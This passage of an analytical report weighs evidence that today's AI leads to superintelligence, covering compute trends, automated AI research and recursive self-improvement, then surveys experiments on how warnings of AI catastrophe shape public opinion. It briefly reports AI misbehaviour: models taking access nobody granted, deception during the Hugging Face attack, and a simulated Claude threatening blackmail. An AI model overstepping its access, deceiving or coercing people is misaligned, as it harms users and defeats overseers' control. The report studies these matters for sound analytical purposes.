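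Their distinction counts against the warning that people attach to the precursor claim, but not against the claim itself, since the usual definition of superintelligence refers to ability and a superintelligence without power would still qualify. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a sufficiently capable system can get power that nobody gave it, for instance by breaking into computers or persuading people. Events in 2026 weakened the idea that an AI system has only the access its owners give it, because OpenAI's models took access that no one had granted. But the damage was small, which is about what one would expect if institutions can usually contain such failures.

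### The timing reading

To get from today's AI to superintelligence within a few years, a speaker needs these premises:

1. The resources that go into AI will keep growing at about their recent rate.
2. Capability will rise steadily, or faster and faster, as the resources grow.
3. The level that this trend reaches within a few years will be superintelligence.

Resources are the easiest to quantify. Genewein and colleagues split growth in what they call effective compute into three factors. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, investment in AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year, or a thousandfold over three years. They think this pace might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of this decade, but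 much of it depends on rising investment. If yearly spending stayed level, the other two factors would give 4.5-fold growth a year, or about ninetyfold over three years.

It is much less clear how much capability a thousandfold increase in effective compute would add. If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the step before, the increase would add three steps. If capability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it would also rise a thousandfold. Genewein and colleagues consider either outcome, or anything between them, possible.

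Past measurements of AI capability provide a little evidence about the claim. Epoch AI fitted several curves to the history of four capability measures and compared how well each curve predicted data outside the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. Since those models appeared, the best scores on Epoch AI's own index have risen at a constant rate. A single acceleration followed by constant growth supports the premise that capability rises steadily more than the idea that progress speeds up further progress, which would produce continuing acceleration.

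The premise that the trend leads to superintelligence has the weakest support, because no test defines a score at which superintelligence begins. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls it plausible that the trend will lead in the coming years to capabilities widely acknowledged as AGI, but makes no such statement about superintelligence.

Many projections use the "time horizon", a measure from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks of different lengths, judged by how long a person would need, and finds the length at which a model succeeds at a set rate, generally 50% or 80%. Scientific American gives the horizon of one OpenAI model as two hours and 42 minutes in November 2025, up from a few minutes for GPT-4. These figures are the time a person would need, and a model may finish a three-hour task in minutes.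 The magazine mistakenly, though understandably, describes the horizon as how long a model can keep working before it fails.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), compares such projections with data from inside AI companies. One projection from benchmark scores has the leading models completing 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success on 1 September 2026. That task length is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its agents on real internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the gap shrinks to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. He attributes much of the gap to a selection effect, since benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can grade and real work is messier.

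Naam's comparison is among the most damaging evidence against short timelines that rest on benchmarks, and it dates from late November 2026, so no later event has overtaken it. He also lists the replies he has received: the capability index may be the wrong basis for the projection, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he could study, and some of the tasks that researchers gave to agents may have been impossible. METR is cautious about its own instruments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so measurements could overstate or understate them.

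Narayanan and Kapoor object to short timelines for a different reason. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades because inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them each happen at their own speed. Their argument is more about when AI will transform society than when superintelligence will exist. A laboratory could have a superintelligent system on its own computers while most hospitals still used software from the previous decade. But someone who hears "superintelligence by 2030" probably expects both to happen at once, and the objection is an important correction to that expectation.

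Rapid adoption in one industry has weakened Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will be adopted slowly. The leading AI laboratories now have AI write most of their code, and they did not need any hospital, court or school to agree first. Their example also bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's rejection of a fast take-off, because a take-off would begin in these laboratories. The pace of AI invention in 2026 does not refute the argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that invention would be as slow as adoption.

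### The research reading

The claim that today's AI or its near descendants will do the research that leads to superintelligence needs four premises:

1. AI already does a substantial part of AI research.
2. AI will come to do all of it, including choosing the problems and judging the results.
3. Each gain in ability will speed up research enough to bring the next gain at least as quickly.
4. This process will continue until it reaches superintelligence.

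Newport dismisses the whole argument as a "warmed-over" idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s and that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details. An idea's age is poor evidence against it, and the companies and METR have published many of those details since he wrote that in September.

#### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the work on inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The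 heaviest users among the researchers ran up bills of as much as $23,000 a day. OpenAI concluded that humans are "still central" to AI development.

Longer tasks need more supervision. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Most of the agents' work was coding, evaluation, troubleshooting and watching runs, with little high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but available computing power had also risen substantially, so the agents' contribution to the increase is unknown.

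Google reported a smaller effect. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety report on a new model, found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. Decrypt reported that month that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The fact that AI writes most of the code is therefore weak evidence that it is speeding up research.

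Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, appeared to contradict the report. In a Financial Times interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The company had released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks from 13 October. But Kavukcuoglu was describing AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next models, and *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not claim the process runs on its own.

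Both statements can be true. AI may save time on many steps without shortening the whole project if the slowest step takes as long as before, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The speakers' incentives also differed. Reporting a large acceleration in a safety report could commit the company to extra precautions, while a chief executive in a newspaper interview benefits from seeming to be ahead. Kavukcuoglu's remarks are newer and may reflect a real change since October, but he gave no figure to compare with the report's finding, so his remarks weaken it only slightly.

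The most detailed outside evidence concerns Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks working inside the company, where its staff examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index, METR estimated that growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

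METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that about 80% of it was due to AI. Anthropic's pace rose by 0.9 times its old value. If such shares simply add up, AI contributed about 0.7 of that 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the material could help competitors, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The estimate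 is still the best available support for the premise that AI already does a substantial part of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says it came from people who had not expected a substantial acceleration.

#### An extrapolation from OpenAI's figures

The premise that AI will come to do all of the research is a forecast, and OpenAI's two percentages can be used to make a simple one. The calculation below, which is this report's and not OpenAI's, shows when agents would complete 99% of two-to-four-hour tasks if the change between March and October 2026 continued. It extends that change first as a straight line in percentage points and then as a straight line in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

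| Step | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23 | ln(0.23 / 0.77) = −1.21 |
| October 2026 | 46 | ln(0.46 / 0.54) = −0.16 |
| Gain per month, over 7 months | 23 / 7 = 3.29 | 1.05 / 7 = 0.150 |
| Target of 99% | 99 | ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.60 |
| Distance still to go | 53 | 4.76 |
| Months after October | 53 / 3.29 ≈ 16 | 4.76 / 0.150 ≈ 32 |
| Date | February 2028 | June 2029 |

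The log-odds line is more realistic, because a straight line in percentage points passes 100%, an impossible success rate, within weeks of reaching 99%. On the log-odds line, the odds of success grow by about 16% every month, and the last few percentage points take longest because each one removes a larger share of the remaining failures. The data don't favour either line, though, since there are only two data points and both lines pass through them.

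The dates are also sensitive to errors in OpenAI's percentages, which are estimates. If the true values were 26% in March and 43% in October, the straight-line projection would be 23 months and the log-odds projection about 45. The percentages also depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. They understate progress if researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if researchers learn to hand over only what agents do well.

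A success rate on tasks of two to four hours cannot show what happens on longer ones. A 480-hour project, about three months of one person's work, might consist of 160 three-hour steps, each of which has to succeed. At 99% per step, and if failures are independent, the chance of finishing without an error is 0.99¹⁶⁰, or about 20%. At October's 46%, it is practically zero. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so the chance could be much higher. It could also be lower, because a long project involves decisions that no short task includes, such as whether to abandon the original question.

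Superintelligence is even further from what these figures measure. A person can do each task in the set in an afternoon. An agent that completed all of them would match a competent researcher on tasks of that length, and the scale cannot measure performance beyond that.

More elaborate projections have the same problem. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude, the company's AI model, would lead its internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Todd uses a better measure than a single range of task lengths, but he still assumes that AI will take over the parts of research it does worst at the same rate as the parts it has already taken over. In late 2025 Scientific American described those harder parts as setting goals, designing experiments and deciding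 which changes count as genuine progress. Planning makes up a small share of the agents' work at OpenAI, which suggests that these parts are still harder for AI.

#### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Full automation would still not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because research may get harder as fast as the researchers get better. As a simplified example, suppose an advance makes AI 10% better at research, and the faster research then produces a further gain of *r* times 10%, then *r* times that, and so on. If *r* is 0.2, the gains are 10%, 2%, 0.4% and so on, and never total more than 12.5%. If *r* is 1, every round adds another 10%, and if *r* is above 1, each gain is larger than the last.

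In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts *r* between 0.1 and 0.2 in the simplified picture. He argues that ideas get harder to find, that real research is harder for AI than benchmarks suggest, and that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources. This is the most direct objection to the research reading, because it would hold even if AI did every part of the work. Naam still expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of other technologies.

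METR's findings, published less than six weeks later, have weakened Naam's case without overturning it. He had written that there was no runaway acceleration, but METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If the pace doubles once and then holds steady, however, advances come sooner but there is no explosion. To show that *r* has reached 1, METR would need evidence that improvements made by AI are still raising the pace, and one year of data is too short for that. Mowshowitz, who thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that would matter most here.

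In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July 2026 were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, the point at which Anthropic's own rules call for more caution. This finding is about the speed of research and gives no reason to think that the models were close to superintelligence.

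The remaining premise, that the process would continue until it reached superintelligence, depends on the shape of the growth. Genewein and colleagues distinguish exponential growth, in which each doubling takes the same time, from hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity. In a simple hyperbolic case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes twelve months, the next two take six and three, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years, which is the mathematical origin of the word "singularity". No physical process grows this way for long. Shortages and delays eventually flatten the curve into an S. Genewein and colleagues say the automation of AI research "has only just begun", and nobody knows whether the curve would flatten above or below the level of superintelligence.

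## Experiments on how such messages change beliefs and the will to act

The claim that today's AI leads to superintelligence usually reaches people as part of a larger message, such as a warning of catastrophe or a call for regulation. Researchers have tested many such messages. Warnings of catastrophe tend to raise concern about catastrophe modestly, without consistently lowering concern about AI's current harms. But when people choose which messages would move them to act, they choose these warnings less often than messages about jobs and children. None of these tests isolates the precursor claim, so nobody knows how much of the effect comes from it.

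### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms?

In 2023 an editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, which defends the discussion of existential risk, quotes the editorial as typical of critics who want to stop that discussion. The editorial relies on the distraction hypothesis, which predicts that people who have just read about an AI catastrophe will be less concerned about bias, misinformation or job losses than people who have not.

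Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this prediction in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered the experiments, filing their hypotheses before collecting the data. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

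Each experiment had four groups. Three of them each read five headlines, with their opening lines, on a single topic: AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. The "capability" question asked how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. After the February experiment, the researchers realised that this mixed up causing a harm with being capable of it, so they added questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings compared with no headlines. The adjusted p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large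 if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
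| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines strengthened the belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of present harms also rose in six of seven cases, whereas they would fall if the headlines distracted people from those harms. Only the February increase has solid statistical support.

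The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of present harms in May, whose p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger June experiment, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check the earlier results, did not reproduce it. The 95% confidence interval for the June estimate, calculated from the uncorrected p-value of 0.45, runs from about −0.18 to +0.40. A fall as large as the one in May is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. The fairest reading is the researchers' own, that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, though the title of their article makes a slightly stronger claim.

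Participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. The press release, AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, took its title from this finding, which reflects what people already thought rather than an effect of the headlines. Participants also rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which suggests that many were not picturing human extinction.

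The design also leaves part of the distraction hypothesis untested. Participants could rate every harm as serious, but people with limited time for campaigning and editors with limited front-page space have to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rank risks in the first two experiments, and asked whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their short article reports only the ratings. The public's ratings also don't show whether warnings distract legislators. Participants spent only a few minutes with headlines in early 2024, before current models had done anything as alarming as the Hugging Face attack. Years of such coverage might have a different effect.

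### Wording and content

A warning can change minds through its wording or its content. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing wording alone. Critics often say that human-like language, such as "the model thinks", gives people false ideas about AI. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited 900 Americans without a computing background through Prolific and kept the 815 who correctly answered at least seven of nine questions about what they had read.

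Each participant read one of four packets, each seven or eight pages long. Two explained large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and two explained recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. For each technology, one packet described it in human terms and the other gave the same substance without them. For example, one packet stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while its counterpart stated that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

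The fifth packet, which the researchers called "Doomsday", contained excerpts from three published articles. One was an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, and another was a New York Times report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. The third described a simulation by Anthropic in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Only 100 people received this packet, and 97 passed the reading test.

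Everyone answered questions before and after reading. Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 10 means the data are ten times as probable if reading changed the answers as they are if it did not. The researchers counted a factor above 3 as evidence of a change and one below a third as evidence of no change.

Human-like wording made hardly any difference. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. The catastrophe packet had more effect, but not on most outcomes.

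| Outcome in the catastrophe group | Average change | Bayes factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's responsibility for harm (rank, 1 = most responsible) | +0.02 | 0.21 | No change |
| Developer's responsibility (rank) | +0.05 | 0.31 | No change |
| AI system's own responsibility (rank) | −0.07 | 0.45 | Inconclusive |
| People may lose control of AI (five-point scale) | −0.14 | 0.68 | Inconclusive |
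| AI will match or surpass doctors | −4 points | 0.45 | Inconclusive |
| Would prefer AI to a doctor | −6 points | 0.80 | Inconclusive |
| AI will match or surpass teachers | +4 points | 0.55 | Inconclusive |
| Would prefer AI to human teachers | −4 points | 0.71 | Inconclusive |
| AI will replace human experts | +9 points | 2.60 | Inconclusive |
| AI can substitute for human company | −3 points | 0.51 | Inconclusive |
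| Average of the six replacement questions | 0 points | 0.14 | No change |
| Testing can make AI safe (five-point scale) | −0.32 | 36.87 | Change |
| AI is good for society (five-point scale) | −0.40 | 147,324 | Change |

(In the rows on doctors, teachers, experts and company, "points" are percentage points.)

The enormous size of the last factor reflects how certain the change is, not how large it is. The average rating of AI's effect on society fell by less than half a point on a five-point scale.

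Hou and colleagues judged the catastrophe packet's effect only by comparing readers' answers before and after. This comparison cannot separate the packet's effect from the effects of answering twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to find. The other groups provide a rough control. Among people who read either of the neutral packets about language models, ratings of AI's effect on society rose by 0.13, so the catastrophe packet lowered ratings by about 0.53 relative to the neutral packets.

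The same comparison changes the result on losing control, the outcome closest to the packet's subject. The statements people considered before reading were mild, for instance that AI can influence opinions. Those they considered afterwards were stronger, for instance that people may be unable to turn advanced AI off, so agreement fell in every group. It fell by 0.29 and 0.41 points in the two language-model groups but by only 0.14 in the catastrophe group, so the packet may well have increased fear of losing control, by roughly 0.15 to 0.27 points. The researchers did not test this difference, and with 97 people it is uncertain.

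They also had participants describe a conversation with a chatbot, and report strong evidence that the catastrophe group used more human-like language after reading. But the Bayes factor they give, 2.671, is inconclusive by their own thresholds.

The neutral and catastrophe packets differed in subject, facts and attitude, so the experiment shows that content can matter but not which of these differences mattered. The catastrophe packet put misbehaviour by current models next to warnings about future ones, and included the claim that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". A reader could easily have taken the precursor claim from this, but we can't tell whether anyone did or whether it changed their answers.

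An older experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, similarly reports that Americans supported AI more after reading a text about social progress than after reading one that compared AI to Pandora's box. Pictures, including some of menacing AIs from films, made no difference.

### Direct talk of superintelligence

Some campaigners think the best way to warn people about superintelligence is to explain the danger plainly. Their most favourable evidence comes from a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at the start and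 the end.

The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two surveys the researchers could match, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but people chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 left it unchanged. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

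The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most, raising them by 12 percentage points on average, and none of them lowered theirs. The 32 who had heard a great deal changed theirs by an average of 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

The attendees had chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction, and before the talk they already put the risk far above 5%, the median estimate in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. There was no control group, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who filled in the first survey did not fill in the second. If unpersuaded people were more likely to leave early, the result exaggerates the effect. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of this. Their study is good evidence that an hour of argument can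 change the views of some interested newcomers, but it provides little evidence about people who would never have come.

A pilot study by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, used much shorter material. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four texts, which took about three minutes to read. The texts were a summary of experts' concerns, an explanation of how AI can pursue its goals too literally, an explanation of superintelligence by analogy, and a story of people gradually losing control. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks. Of those who read the analogy, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned. The story scored highest on average, but the differences among the four texts were not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

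Wilson measured concern only by asking people how the text had changed it. This encourages participants who want to be helpful to report a change, and 20 of them were his friends and relatives. AI Impacts' informal poll, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, asked the same question before and after and found a much smaller effect. In its main round, some 500 Americans estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause extinction or a substantial loss of human power, read one short argument, and answered again. 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

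Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people using AI as a catastrophic tool, raised estimates most, followed by arguments about dangerous new agents. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out in full one argument of the second kind, that people will build highly competent AI with goals of its own, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and so lose control of the future.

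The argument from expert opinion did worst. A commenter on the post suggested that, because the argument mentioned that experts put the chance of extinction at around 5%, it may have lowered participants' own estimates, which had averaged 24% at the start.

Two other results from the poll are reasons for caution about relying on small tests like these. AI Impacts had included a dummy argument, which presented AI's growing contribution to music production as a threat to humanity. Participants found it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, though it was also among the worst at raising their estimates. In an early round, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimate and 7 raised it. A warning that works on its own may therefore fail in public debate, where opponents usually reply. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments, but they came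 from a moderator, and the guest could answer them.

### What people say would move them to act

Campaigners need people to sign petitions, write to politicians or vote differently, but someone can believe a warning without doing any of these. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue, for three psychological reasons, that warnings of extinction are a poor way to get people to act.

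According to terror management theory, people avoid thinking about their own death, and a reminder of it makes them defend their existing view of the world and dismiss whatever reminded them. If so, a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would hold people's attention only briefly.

People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year will be 1,024 times as large after ten years, but a person who adds the first year's increase each time expects it to be only 11 times as large. To that person, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. This matters for the precursor claim because speakers often support it with a trend line. But public doubt reflects this mistake only if AI is growing exponentially. Some measures of AI capability, such as Epoch AI's index, have recently risen at a steady rate, so people who expect steady progress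 are not necessarily wrong.

The last reason is the self-reference effect. People remember and engage with information better when they can relate it to themselves, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and most people know of one only from films. Nuclear war seems to be a counterexample, since the 1983 television film *The Day After* did affect public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its viewers had learned about Hiroshima at school, and that millions had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

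They acknowledge that they are applying these theories to AI by inference, without direct experimental evidence. Their evidence from search data is not much stronger. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through several prominent warnings, including the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The timing supports the idea that individual deaths move people more than the possibility of human extinction. But Google Trends gives relative figures, so a figure near zero can still represent many searches. Someone worried about extinction might also search for a different term, such as "AI danger", or not search at all.

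Their best evidence is a message test with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages, and so saw every message about three times on average. The aim was to find out what would lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative.

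Messages about jobs ranked as the most persuasive, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Participants were more likely to pick the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk ranked last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

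This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because people have to choose between them, but it cannot show how strong any message is. Each question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to come last even if all six would lead people to protest, or if none would. The study had no control group, and Trippenbach and colleagues did not record whether anyone acted on the messages. In their focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the risk to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So the theme that won the test may not be the one that prompts the most letters to politicians.

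Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about extinction. A single first-person message about an AI therapist lowered the mental-health theme's average score, which would have been zero without it. Unlucky wording could have lowered the existential-risk theme's score in the same way, but that theme scored poorly across so many groups that wording is less likely to explain the whole result.

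The researchers have a stake in the answer. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. Jai Bhambra works for the communications agency Blue State, and Rowan Emslie for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Their strategy is to begin with harms people already care about and use the resulting pressure to win rules, such as safety testing and independent audits, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes from a survey in June 2025, so the message test confirmed a plan its sponsors favoured. But the researchers had no obvious reason to want the existential risk message to fail, and they write that early warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act.

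The findings of the message test and the Harvard study are compatible. An hour of argument can raise an interested audience's estimate of the risk, even if a single sentence about extinction is less effective than one about jobs among people who did not seek out either message. The message test is the better guide for a campaigner planning a poster or short advertisement, because it used a broad sample and a similar format.

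Other tests also favour concrete subjects. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories of corporate interests and inevitable harm, and to explain how people can design AI to serve the public. The advice comes from interviews, group discussions and survey experiments with 8,255 Americans. These ran from December 2022 to August 2024, according to the institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The institute was looking for ways to talk about AI's effects on society, such as bias, so its work is only indirect evidence about messages on superintelligence.

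*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) came closer to measuring action, in a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies. The survey described a Democratic or Republican candidate who took one of three positions on AI, with party and position randomly assigned, and asked whether this made people more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Support for making AI companies liable for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Toscano and Stone warn that people's reports about changing their vote deserve some scepticism. Their institute had also campaigned against limits on state AI laws, one of the positions they tested. None of the positions concerned superintelligence.

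### A real incident in place of a warning

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the closest anyone has come to testing the link between present and future AI. It covers two rounds of focus-group dial tests, held in July and August 2026 with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial while they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message.

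The script began with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and went on to catastrophic risks and proposed rules. In the first round, it supported its warning of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The full extent of the Hugging Face attack became public before the second round, and Engagious replaced the references to the three executives with a simple account of the attack, including the models' use of deception.

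The firm says the new version had a sizable persuasive effect. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed the future risks as implausible fearmongering. This suggests that an event involving current systems can make a warning about future ones believable when a company head's word cannot. It is also consistent with the AI Impacts poll, where expert opinion did poorly, and with the argument by Trippenbach and colleagues that abstract dangers need a familiar example.

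The evidence is suggestive at best. Engagious gives no figures for the effect and did not assign people to the two scripts at random. In the second script, Engagious also added an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI dehumanises them. The participants and the news had changed as well. Even if the account of the attack caused the whole improvement, people may have responded to its new facts about current models rather than to the link it drew to future ones.

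Participants in the first round also supported the six policies in the script, including government testing and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds in a proper sample, campaigners may not need to convince people about superintelligence to win their support for rules that would apply to it.

### How to test the precursor claim itself

None of these studies varies the precursor claim while holding the warning constant. Hoes and Gilardi varied the whole subject of their headlines. Hou and colleagues' catastrophe packet combined evidence about current models with warnings about future ones, and Wilson compared four arguments. An experiment could isolate the claim by giving everyone the same warning and varying only the sentence that makes the claim.

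All participants could read that superintelligent AI would far exceed people at nearly all intellectual work, that losing control of it could cause a global catastrophe, and that governments should require proof of safety before anyone builds it. Half of them would also read, "Companies will build it by extending the methods behind today's chatbots." The other half would read a sentence of the same length that does not specify how it would be built, such as "It could work on a great many different problems at once."

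This version tests only the method reading. A sentence saying that superintelligence will arrive by 2030, or that today's AI will do the research that produces it, would test a different claim and need its own groups of participants. Combining all three claims in one sentence would bring back the ambiguity that makes existing results hard to interpret.

The experiment should also vary the speaker, because listeners may treat the same sentence as a confession from one person and an advertisement from another. Half of each group would read that the words came from the head of a large AI company, and the other half that they came from a university computer scientist with no ties to the industry. This makes four groups:

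| | With the link to today's AI | Without the link |
|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company | Group A | Group B |
| Independent computer scientist | Group C | Group D |

Comparing A and C with B and D shows the link's average effect, and comparing the A–B gap with the C–D gap shows whether that effect differs between the two speakers.

#### How many people it would take

Suppose that 50% of people who read the warning without the link support a strict law, and that the link raises this to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the number of people needed in each of the two conditions is

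n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / (0.55 − 0.50)²

= 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,560.

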